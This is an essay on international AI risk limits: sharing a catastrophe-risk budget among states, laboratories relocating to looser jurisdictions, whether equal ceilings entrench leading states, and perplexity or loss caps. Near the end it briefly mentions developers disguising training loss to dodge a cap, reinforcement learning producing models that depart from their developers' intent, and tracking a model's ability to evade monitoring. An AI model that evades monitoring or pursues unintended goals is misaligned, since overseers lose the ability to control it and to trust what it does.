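Whoever sets a risk budget also has to guess how many projects will share it. In the 1960s, estimates of the number of future Mars missions ranged from 64 to about 90, and each mission's fair share depended on the estimate. The number of AI projects is harder to predict because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. If fifty new projects in developing countries each claimed a risk of 1.75 in 100,000, their combined risk alone would be almost nine times the budget.

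Governments could shrink every state's share as newcomers arrived, but a developer that had spent years designing a project to meet one limit would then breach the new one. They could also reserve part of the budget for later entrants. That would be fairer to poor countries, most of which will start late, but the leading states would have to accept tighter limits now for projects that might never exist. Either way, the shares should belong to states rather than projects, because otherwise a state could double its allowance by splitting one laboratory in two.

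The largest gap in the proposal is the total, because no group of governments has agreed on an acceptable yearly probability of AI catastrophe. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an example, and it is less cautious than it sounds. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that probability amounts to an average of 830,000 deaths a year, and a government would struggle to get public approval for any other technology with that level of risk.

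Most countries would have no use for their own share of the permitted risk in the near future, but they would be exposed to all of it, so they might well vote for a much smaller total. Giving every state a veto would respect their position but could bring the total close to zero, which amounts to a very strict uniform ceiling. A majority vote would avoid that but would expose the losing states to a risk they had rejected.

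Allocating the permitted risk by population or need would at least give these countries something to bargain with. A state with no AI project could leave its share unused, which would make the world safer. It could also sell the share to a leading state and spend the money on clinics. Total risk would then return to the agreed level, with the extra danger coming from a laboratory in California or Beijing.

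## Moving risky projects to states with looser limits

A rich country's laboratory could use a poor state's share of the permitted risk by moving there, even if the state did not sell that share. Looser limits written for poor countries might then mostly benefit companies from rich ones.

### How a project would move

Suppose again that the limit is 1 in 10,000 in rich states and 1 in 500 in poor ones. A company in California has designed a run with a risk of 1 in 1,000, which would be illegal at home. It sets up a subsidiary in a poor state or rents servers there. Its engineers stay in California and send their code and data over the network.

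When the run ends, the company copies the model back. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second would transfer in about 27 minutes. If American law forbids using the model in the United States, the company can leave it on the foreign servers and sell access to customers elsewhere.

The host state gets rent, some tax revenue and a few permanent jobs. Its government has little reason to inspect the project strictly, since the company might then move to another poor state with the same looser limit. The argument for the looser limit was that a poor country might get its first decent medical advice, but this company will sell to whoever pays most. People everywhere bear the extra risk, and each company that makes the same move adds to it.

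### Sponsors of convenience on the seabed

The closest legal precedent comes from deep-sea mining. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority manages them. A private company may mine there only if a state that has joined the convention sponsors it. The Authority reserves half of the proposed mining areas for itself and developing states.

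In April 2008 Nauru and Tonga each sponsored a company that wanted to explore reserved areas of the seabed. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that Nauru had fewer than 10,000 people and a GDP of $34 million. A serious accident could have bankrupted the country. According to ASIL, Nauru asked the International Seabed Authority in March 2010 to seek a legal opinion on how much a sponsor might owe, and warned that developing countries would in effect be shut out if they could not limit their liability. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered in an advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

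The Chamber began with the text of the convention, where it found several preferences for developing states, including the reserved areas, training and the transfer of technology. But the convention promotes their participation only "as specifically provided for", and none of its general provisions on sponsors' responsibilities or liability gives developing states lighter treatment. The Chamber concluded that those provisions apply equally to all sponsors.

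The Chamber then gave a practical reason for equality, which was that companies based in developed states might set up subsidiaries in developing ones and acquire their nationality and sponsorship in the hope of lighter regulation. The spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would jeopardise "uniform application of the highest standards" of environmental protection. This danger supported a conclusion the Chamber had already drawn from the treaty's text, so different wording could have led to a different answer. The Chamber also said that rules on a sponsor's direct obligations could still treat developed and developing states differently.

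One such rule was already in the mining regulations, which require sponsors to take a precautionary approach and refer to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, under which states do so "according to their capabilities". The Chamber therefore accepted that the requirements may be stricter for developed sponsors. This allowance does not extend to the duty to follow best environmental practices, and it depends on a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field, a more specific test than whether the state counts as developing. The Chamber added that developing states should receive the help they need, including training, to take part on an equal footing.

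This leaves some room for the evasion that the Chamber feared. If a state with few marine scientists may take fewer precautions, a company has a reason to seek its sponsorship. But the company can't gain much, because its own duties under its contract and the Authority's regulations are the same whichever state sponsors it.

### What happened to Nauru's company

Equal standards did not keep foreign companies out of the reserved areas. Nauru Ocean Resources and its Tongan counterpart are now wholly owned subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Greenpeace International's *Corporate Capture of the Deep Sea* (2026), a campaign document against the industry, argues that the firm used the two countries to reach minerals meant for developing states. The firm was drawn by access to the seabed rather than by lax rules. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect foreign companies to pursue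 any privilege reserved for poor states in the same way, including subsidised computing power.

In April 2025 the firm turned to a more convenient regulator in one of the richest countries in the world. It bypassed the Authority and applied to mine through an American subsidiary under American law. The United States has never joined UNCLOS. The firm's chief executive had said he was concerned that the Authority's regulations might "not allow commercial enterprises to operate". Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported in November that the firm expected an American decision by mid-December.

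Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, uses "referential arbitrage" for this kind of exit, in which a state leaves an institution but is still bound by the rules behind it. He argues that customary law obliges even a state outside the convention to prevent harm, exercise due diligence and assess environmental impacts before mining. He also notes that sediment stirred up by mining spreads beyond the licensed area.

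### Does the reasoning carry over to AI?

The Chamber's practical argument applies to AI at least as well as to mining. A mining company that changes its sponsoring state still works on the same seabed and needs approval from the same Authority. By contrast, an AI company can move both its legal home and its computing, and no global authority has to approve a training run.

The textual argument does not apply to AI, because there is no AI treaty to interpret. Governments could write a looser limit for developing states into a new treaty, and the opinion would not make that unlawful. The Chamber was also deciding how carefully a state must supervise a company, not how much danger the company may create.

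An allowance for the host state's limited capability would give a relocated project very little help. A California laboratory that moved there would still have its testers and security staff, whether they moved too or worked remotely, so the host's poverty might excuse a lapse by its regulator but not one by the laboratory.

The liability rules are a weaker model for AI. A sponsoring state owes compensation only if it failed in its own duties and this failure caused the damage, so a state that has adopted and enforced reasonable laws owes nothing for the company's mistakes. That protects a country like Nauru from ruin, and the company may still have to pay for a damaged seabed. But neither the state nor the company could compensate the world for an AI catastrophe, so a treaty would have to rely on stopping dangerous runs beforehand.

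### Flags of convenience

Relocation can be much more common when it takes only paperwork. Every merchant ship flies the flag of a state that regulates it, and many states accept foreign owners through open registers, which critics call flags of convenience. At the start of 2026, owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*. The ten largest open registers hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. About 5,400 ships fly the Liberian flag, compared with 789 that fly the Greek one.

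Ships that fly flags of convenience are not always unsafe. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers each had at most one potential weakness on the 19 criteria used by the International Chamber of Shipping. The Chamber represents the industry, so it may be lenient, but its table draws on inspections by port authorities.

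Those inspections probably explain much of the result. A shipowner can choose a lenient flag but still has to call at ports in stricter states. Several maritime treaties, on matters such as safety, pollution and crew training, require that ships from states outside the treaty get "no more favourable treatment" than ships from states inside it. According to RISK4SEA's *Ships of Non-Parties*, inspectors make sure that these ships, which carry no treaty certificates, undergo equivalent surveys and reach an equivalent level of safety. Lo Piccolo's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause*, a guide from the Bahamas ship registry, says the rule prevents ships whose states ratified a treaty from being put at a competitive disadvantage.

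Some shipowners still escape rules by changing the flag their ships sail under. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* describes a surge in this "flag-hopping" and in the shadow fleet as sanctions and regulations tightened. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) mentions work on guidelines for ship registration, partly to deal with fraud, but they will not be mandatory.

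An AI treaty could copy the port rule by refusing market access to any model whose developer had not met the strict limit, wherever the model was trained. A company that lost its European and American customers would have much less to gain from moving. But a ship has to enter a port to earn money, whereas a model may cause a catastrophe during training, before there is anything to sell. A company could also keep a model solely for its own research.

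### Do firms really move to escape strict rules?

Economists have tested this mostly on pollution, and the effects they find are usually small. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, found that strict rules can slightly reduce trade, employment and the number of plants in the short run, mainly in polluting and energy-intensive industries, but the losses are small compared with general trends in production.

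Ederington, Levinson and Minier argued in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) that an average over all industries understates the effect of pollution rules on those that can move easily. In most industries, controlling pollution is a small part of total costs, and the industries that spend the most on it tend to be the hardest to move.

Both parts of this explanation are relevant to AI. If a strict state only required more tests and reports, the cost would be small compared with the price of a frontier training run, and few companies would leave their investors and engineers to avoid it. A ceiling, however, can prohibit a company's main project, and no saving on wages or electricity would make up for that. The Metals Company moved to the American system when its chief executive feared rules that would prevent mining rather than make it slightly more expensive.

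AI developers have already crossed borders to get around a restriction on computing. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had carried suitcases full of hard drives to Malaysia, where they trained models on rented servers with Nvidia chips. American export controls had made those chips hard to obtain in China. The engineers were avoiding a chip shortage rather than a safety rule, but a company could use the same method to avoid a risk limit. Whoever controls the supply of chips could try to prevent this by attaching conditions to their use.

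### Computing power in the Gulf

The largest new site to which risky projects could move is a five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. G42, the Emirati company with its own capability thresholds, is planning it with American partners. The campus would include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster linked to OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Zanon (2026) notes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Builders have finished the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, and these are now being commissioned, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

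Even that first phase would be enough for a frontier run. Suppose it holds 100,000 chips that use two kilowatts each, including cooling, and that each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The chips would take just under three days to reach 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which Bilge's treaty would stop a training run.

The rest may differ from the plan. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that planners now want a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Foreign inspectors would find dispersed and fortified sites harder to monitor.

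Cheap energy and government money are enough to explain why companies are going to the Gulf, and no strict limit exists yet for them to escape, so this is not evidence that they are avoiding safety rules. But if governments adopted a strict limit, the Gulf would have the capacity to host projects that moved to escape it. The UAE would be an obvious destination if it counted as a developing state, which is doubtful for such a rich country. The poorest countries have almost no data centres, so an exemption for all developing states would attract projects to the richer developing states first.

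### Binding the home state as well

One remedy is to apply the limits of both the host state and the developer's home state, so that the stricter one always governs. The Californian company would then have to stay below 1 in 10,000 wherever it trained. Similarly, under the seabed regime, if a company has the nationality of one state but another state or its nationals "effectively control" it, both states must sponsor it.

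Deciding who controls a company is difficult. Whomersley (2023), in *Effective control*, a discussion paper for the Authority, separates economic control, held by the ultimate owner, from regulatory control, held by the state that supervises the company. He favours the regulatory reading because the tribunal in the 2014 *Virginia G* case, about a Panamanian-flagged tanker, looked only at how Panama regulated the ship and ignored its Spanish owners. On that reading, a subsidiary that Nauru properly regulates needs no other sponsor. DSCC (2023), a coalition of groups opposed to deep-sea mining, complains that in practice the Authority checks only nationality.

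An AI treaty would need the economic reading of control, and Whomersley's survey of national laws includes some possible models. French law presumes that a shareholder with more than 40% of the votes controls a company if no one else holds more. Under European airline rules, "decisive influence" can come through contracts as well as shares, and Chinese company law covers people who control a firm without owning any of it. For AI, the test should also cover whoever designs and directs the training run. Otherwise, a foreign laboratory could rent servers from a locally owned company and claim that it has no control.

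A defender of looser limits could accept the relocation objection and reserve those limits for projects that local people own and run. That would answer most of the objection, but it would also exclude the foreign money and engineers that a poor country would probably need to train a frontier model.

The remedy would not make local projects safer, either. A domestic developer has no other home state to hold it to a stricter limit, and a run with a 1 in 500 risk endangers the rest of the world as much when a domestic developer does it as when a foreign company does. The remedy also fails if the foreign company's home state has no strict limit, as when The Metals Company turned to the United States, or if the company moves its headquarters and senior staff along with its servers.

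Open-weight models create another gap. A company could train a model within its home state's limit and publish the weights, and an unconnected developer in a state with a looser limit could then train the model further. The first state's limit would not apply to the second project because the company would not control it. If the second developer published the result, people in states with stricter limits could download it too.

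In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes basing safety obligations on what a system can do, not on who built it. These obligations would cover domestic developers, modified open-weight models and relocated laboratories alike, so moving would bring no legal advantage. They would still need enforcement, and Stauffacher warns that oversight of large data centres will become less effective as capable models start to run on smaller devices.

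## Whether an equal ceiling protects the states already ahead

If safety obligations depended only on what a system can do, American and Nigerian laboratories would face the same rules. A critic in Abuja could object that this equality comes too late, since Nigerian companies would have to build their models under a binding limit that American companies did not face when they built theirs.

The charge that an equal ceiling protects the leading states rests on three premises: those states advanced without a limit, a limit will arrive only once they are ahead, and it will then stop other states from following them. If all three are true, the ceiling would protect the leaders' position even if everyone who voted for it cared only about safety.

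The first premise is true, and the second would be true of any treaty governments signed in the next few years. Whether the third is true depends on the kind of limit they choose.

### Ladders in trade

The economist Ha-Joon Chang made a well-known version of this charge about trade in his 2002 book *Kicking Away the Ladder*. The title comes from a complaint about Britain by the nineteenth-century German economist Friedrich List. Chang argued that rich countries now press poor ones to open their markets and protect patents, though they often did neither while catching up. The average American tariff on manufactured imports was around 40% for much of the nineteenth century, and the Netherlands had no patent law between 1869 and 1912.

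The trade economist Douglas Irwin objected that Chang had not shown that tariffs made these countries rich, since they might have grown for other reasons. The AI version of Chang's argument avoids this objection, because nobody doubts that the leading models came out of large training runs. But a risky training run can endanger everyone, whereas an American tariff in 1880 made British steel harder to sell without endangering people in other countries.

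Some people in the leading states openly want a larger lead. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), argues that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure. The paper is about data centres rather than risk limits, but a government that reads such papers and then proposes a worldwide ceiling should expect suspicion.

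### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have already adopted a treaty that limits a dangerous technology and favours the states that had it first. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. The treaty let them keep their weapons for the time being and required every other member to promise never to acquire any.

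India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the negotiations it had asked for balanced obligations, under which the nuclear powers would also accept limits on their arsenals. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several more in 1998. Later that year Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, published a defence of the tests called "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons received two promises in return for agreeing not to acquire them. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament.

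The record on Article IV is mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped many developing countries use nuclear techniques in medicine and farming. But after India's 1974 test, the main exporters formed a suppliers' group and tightened their controls, especially on equipment that can make fuel for either a reactor or a bomb. In 2008 the group exempted India from some of its rules, so a country that had never joined the treaty got access to nuclear trade that treaty members had accepted restrictions to get. Stauffacher writes that people in the Global South widely think this side of the bargain has under-delivered, and treats it as a warning for AI.

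Article VI is even more contentious. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. Yet all five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect, and China is enlarging its arsenal. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must both hold and conclude disarmament negotiations. Article VI sets no deadline, and the treaty's members gave up much of their leverage when they extended it indefinitely in 1995.

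A rule that entrenches the leaders can still be better for everyone else than no rule. The treaty, for example, has probably made non-nuclear states safer. President John F. Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them now. Historians disagree about how much of this is due to the treaty, but a country without a bomb clearly benefits if its neighbours don't have one either.

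The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor precedent against a uniform AI ceiling because it set different rules for states with and without nuclear weapons. India objected to this division. A ceiling that stopped American and Chinese projects at the same level as Indian ones would avoid that objection, while a looser limit for developing states would again create two classes, this time in their favor. An AI treaty would resemble the nuclear one if it let existing frontier projects continue above a level that newcomers were not allowed to exceed, or if it exempted the leading states' military projects.

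### How far ahead are the leaders?

The lead is very large in computing power and much smaller in the models themselves.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The American share is growing, and Epoch's figure for the first half of 2026 was 78%, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is higher by number of chips, about 18%, but its chips are weaker on average, partly because of export controls.

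Epoch worked this out mainly from customs records, which is possible because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The records show where the chips went, but not who uses them. Chinese engineers who took their hard drives to Malaysia were using computing power that such a count would credit to Malaysia.

The charge that leading states are kicking away the ladder fits American export controls better than any risk limit yet proposed, because the controls restrict other countries' access to chips and let American companies buy as many as they like. The World Internet Conference proposal criticises such "technological blockades" and argues that they have failed to stop AI from spreading and may erode the advantage of the countries that impose them.

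The models are closer together. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight models since 2024 were also two to six months behind at release, so the gap has not clearly narrowed or widened.

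Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months in early 2026. The lag may be longer in hacking, which matters more for catastrophic risk. AISI, the British government's testing institute, put it at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months for earlier models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months. AISI and Barry used different tests, so the figures don't show that the lag grew again over the summer.

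Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is longer. The developers three months behind the frontier are Chinese and American companies with a great deal of computing power, not developers from poor countries. A ministry in Malawi could download Kimi and have a model about as capable as the best public model from three months earlier, if it could find enough chips to run it, but training such a model would be far beyond its means.

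### A leader and a follower under five rules

A simple example shows how much the form of a limit matters. Suppose a model's capability equals the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. The leader has 100 units of computing power and an efficiency of 4, so its capability is 400. The follower has 10 units and an efficiency of 1, so its capability is 10. Each doubles its computing power and efficiency every year, so its capability quadruples.

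After four years the two would stand as follows:

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 102,400 | 2,560 | 40 times |
| No model above a capability of 400 | 400 | 400 | None |
| No training run above 100 units of computing power | 6,400 | 1,600 | 4 times |
| Every developer spends 5 units on proof of safety | 102,080 | 2,480 | 41 times |
| No new developer may pass a capability of 100 | 102,400 | 100 | 1,024 times |

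With no limit, the follower stays 40 times less capable than the leader, which at this rate of growth puts it two years and eight months behind.

The capability cap stops the leader immediately and lets the follower draw level after those two years and eight months. The third premise of the charge is false here, because the rule holds back only the leader. But this requires the cap to cover models that already exist. If governments set it at 100 and let developers keep models they had already trained, the leader could go on selling a model at 400 while the follower had to stop at 100. The rule would be equal on paper but would work much like the nuclear treaty.

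Even a strict capability cap leaves the leading country with more chips. Two countries may have equally good models, but the one with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many copies, and so get more research and software from them. The cap sets the same limit on how capable or dangerous each system may be, but does little to limit how much work each country can do with AI.

Under the compute cap, the follower's training runs become as large as the leader's after about three years and four months. The gap narrows from 40 times to 4 and then stays there, because the leader keeps its better methods. It might even grow again, because by the fourth year the leader owns enough chips for 16 runs of the maximum size at once, while the follower can manage only one, so the leader can try many more ideas. The leader can also pay higher salaries and learn from more users. Interconnects'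 *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead of open-weight developers by training their models directly on users' feedback.

The proof of safety sets the follower back most in the first year, when the 5 units it requires are half of the follower's computing power but only a twentieth of the leader's. The leader's advantage rises that year from 40 times to 76. As both grow, the 5 units become a smaller share of their computing power, and after four years the advantage is nearly back to where it would have been without the proof. A developer with only 4 units is shut out entirely, because it can't complete the proof even with all its computing power.

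Bank regulation offers a way to reduce this burden. Stauffacher describes how, after the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on extra capital requirements and closer supervision for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left other banks to national rules. He would likewise apply binding AI obligations only above a threshold set between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and combined with demonstrated capability. Small developers would have no binding obligations until they approached the frontier, but they would then face the full cost with less money than the companies already there.

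The critics have most reason to fear the ban on new entrants, because it freezes the ranking and lets the leader keep improving. A government could introduce such a ban without calling it one, for example by licensing only developers with a long record of safe frontier training.

The example favours followers by assuming that they keep improving at the same pace after the leader stops. Much of their progress may come from copying, and they could slow down with nobody ahead to copy.

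Catching up increases the risk to everyone else too. If ten developers reach the ceiling instead of one, and their failures are independent, the total risk is about ten times as high. Misuse may also become easier once a capability is widely available. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Governments that want a capability cap to be fair to followers therefore need to set it at a level they could tolerate many developers reaching, which is lower than the level they might accept for two.

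### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

The leading companies have begun to suggest limits on themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

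OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 8 means the next word is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, and better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss, instead. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki says that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but that the need for shared safety measures is more urgent. Mowshowitz also quotes a commenter who thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

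A limit on perplexity would affect followers in roughly the same way as the capability cap in the example. The best laboratories would reach it first and have to wait while others approached. How much the others gained would depend on what the leaders did in the meantime. Suppose the cap stays at 400 for two years and then rises to 1,600. If the leader added no chips and didn't improve its methods during the wait, it would need another year to reach the new level, and the follower would arrive eight months later. If the leader kept buying chips and improving its methods, it could reach 1,600 almost immediately and would be 20 months ahead. Either gap is better for the follower than the original 32 months.

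The conditions for raising the ceiling are less favourable to followers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) summarises Pachocki's idea that each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A company with hundreds of safety researchers will reach the milestone sooner than one with five. Unless the leaders shared their monitoring methods, followers would have to produce a costly proof of safety each time the cap rose.

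Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes them and includes his numbers.

Loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward it for solving problems or writing working code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

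Developers could also cheat. Kaplan thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as strong, and that it would give up almost nothing by doing so.

He still worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

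Kaplan makes these points about safety, but they also matter for followers. If a limit covers only the first stage of training, companies will compete in the second, where an established company has more environments, more users and more money to spend on both. Like the compute cap, a cap on loss would then narrow the gap without closing it. Kaplan also recommends tracking a model's overall capability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit that included these measures would be harder to escape and would bind the leaders more tightly. It would also require more tests, which small developers would have the most trouble paying for.

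Both companies have a commercial interest in where the limit is set, and each might prefer a measure on which its rival looks stronger. That is a good reason to have outsiders choose the measure, but it doesn't weaken Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3.

### Who would use a looser limit?

If governments still adopt a ceiling that favours the leading states, a looser limit for developing states seems to be the obvious remedy. Whether it works depends on which of those states could use it.

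Suppose the leader in the example stays at 400 and developing states may go up to 1,600. If the follower qualifies as a developing state, it passes the leader after two years and eight months, and a year later it is four times as capable. A poor state with a hundredth of a unit of computing power and the same efficiency as the follower would take more than seven and a half years to reach 400, even on the generous assumption that its capability quadruples every year. Until then neither limit affects it, so it gains nothing from being allowed to go higher.

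The looser limit therefore helps the strongest state that qualifies for it. That would be China if it counted as a developing country, and its best open-weight model is already only about three months behind the frontier. The United States would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that held its own companies back while its closest rival overtook them. Without the United States, a treaty would leave most of the world's AI computing power outside any ceiling, and poor countries would be exposed to any harm it caused.

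If the rules excluded China from the looser limit, the next most capable states would benefit. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could have more influence on catastrophic AI risk than most researchers assume, partly because developers might train highly capable models there. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of them among the world's 500 most powerful. The poorest countries have nothing similar, and the looser limit would not bring them any chips.

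A defender of the looser limit could answer that a third or fourth supplier of frontier models would be good for everyone, even if it was Indian rather than Malawian. Buyers would have more choice, and no single government could cut off their access. But a capability cap would deliver much of this benefit without the extra risk, because it lets India catch up with the leaders. The looser limit adds only the chance to go beyond them, to capabilities that governments had just agreed were too dangerous.

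Giving computing power to a state that lacks it, or letting that state use models others have built, would help it more directly than a higher ceiling. Abungu and colleagues expect developing countries to have some say in such matters. They point out that the arguments these countries adopted about economic growth and public health affected international rules on climate and patents, and ask what would happen if the same countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial for their development. The charge that an equal ceiling protects the states already ahead could become an argument of that kind. Poor countries would gain more by using it to demand chips than by using it to demand a higher ceiling.

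### A debt for past risks

Critics who say an equal ceiling protects the states already ahead can be right about what those states did and still propose the wrong remedy. The leading states took risks that nobody else had agreed to, and they kept most of the profits. Arguably, they owe something for this even if no disaster followed.

A common objection is that people owe compensation for harm, not for risk. A driver who speeds through a village without hitting anyone may have to pay a fine, but the villagers can't normally claim damages. One reply is that insurers charge for bearing a risk whether or not an accident happens. On that view, the rest of the world has been bearing the risk of American and Chinese AI projects without being paid for it.

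If the projects so far created a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, the expected loss would be 83,000 lives. At $1 million per life, the premium would be $83 billion, or $10 for every person in the world. Malawi, with about 22 million people, could claim around $220 million. Nobody knows the true probability, so a treaty could not rest on this calculation, but even a very small risk yields an amount that would matter to a poor country's budget.

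The debt could also be justified without estimating past danger. Once governments adopt a ceiling, nobody else can use the freedom that made the leaders rich, so the law protects the leaders' advantage. A share of their profits could compensate the states that arrived too late. The leaders might answer that they have already repaid part of the debt by releasing open-weight models that anyone can use. Those releases deserve only partial credit, because they also made misuse easier.

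If the United States owes Malawi something, it should compensate Malawi with money or access rather than permission to take more risk, because the burden should fall on the United States. A looser limit for Malawi would place very little burden on the American government. It would also put people in Peru and Bangladesh in more danger, although they owe Malawi nothing and have their own claim against the United States.

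Poor states have good reason to doubt that they would receive what they were promised in return for restraint. The nuclear powers also made such a promise, and the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had few means of enforcing it once the treaty had no end date. Stauffacher concludes that a promise of access to AI will be credible only if it is "real, funded, and early".

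## Which states would count as developing

A treaty that gave developing states money, extra time or a looser limit would have to define a developing state. The 1992 climate convention did this by listing the countries with developed-country duties, and China is not one of them. If an AI treaty copied those lists and set a looser limit for everyone else, that limit would apply to China, which makes the best open-weight models.

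According to the UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers*, Annex I consists of the industrialised countries that belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 1992, plus Russia and other formerly communist countries. Annex II contains only those OECD members, which must also pay to help developing countries. All other parties are called "non-Annex I" parties.

Suppose Annex I states had to stay below a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and all other states could go up to 1 in 500. The United Nations (1992) lists Ukraine and Belarus in Annex I, but not China, the United Arab Emirates, India or Kenya. A laboratory in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi could therefore proceed with a run that had a 1 in 1,000 risk, but a laboratory in Kyiv could not.

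### How a list ages

The 1992 lists have also become a poor guide to which countries are rich. The World Bank's high-income group now includes 25 states outside Annex I, among them South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Chile, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Even Nauru, whose worries about liability led to the seabed opinion, is in the group. Belarus, Türkiye and Ukraine are in Annex I but have only upper-middle incomes. The latest update, described in the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), moved no country into or out of the high-income group.

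Nitin Desai, who was deputy secretary-general of the Rio Earth Summit, wants to replace the lists with a measured threshold. In *Justice in climate cooperation*, Desai (2025) counted 20 high-income states outside Annex I and proposed stricter duties for countries that emit more than 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person a year. India, at 2.1 tonnes, would be below that threshold and China, at 8.4, far above it. He still supports differentiation, and in a longer version, The India Forum's *Case Remains for 'Common but Differentiated Responsibility' in Climate Mitigation* (2025), he points out that low-income and lower-middle-income countries account for 49% of the world's population but only about 7% of its cumulative emissions.

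States can amend the lists but have seldom done so. Six countries joined Annex I in 1998, Malta in 2010 and Cyprus in 2013, and all eight were European. Article 4 of the convention requires the approval of the state concerned. A state that joins takes on duties and gets very little in return, so it is unsurprising that the Gulf monarchies have not joined.

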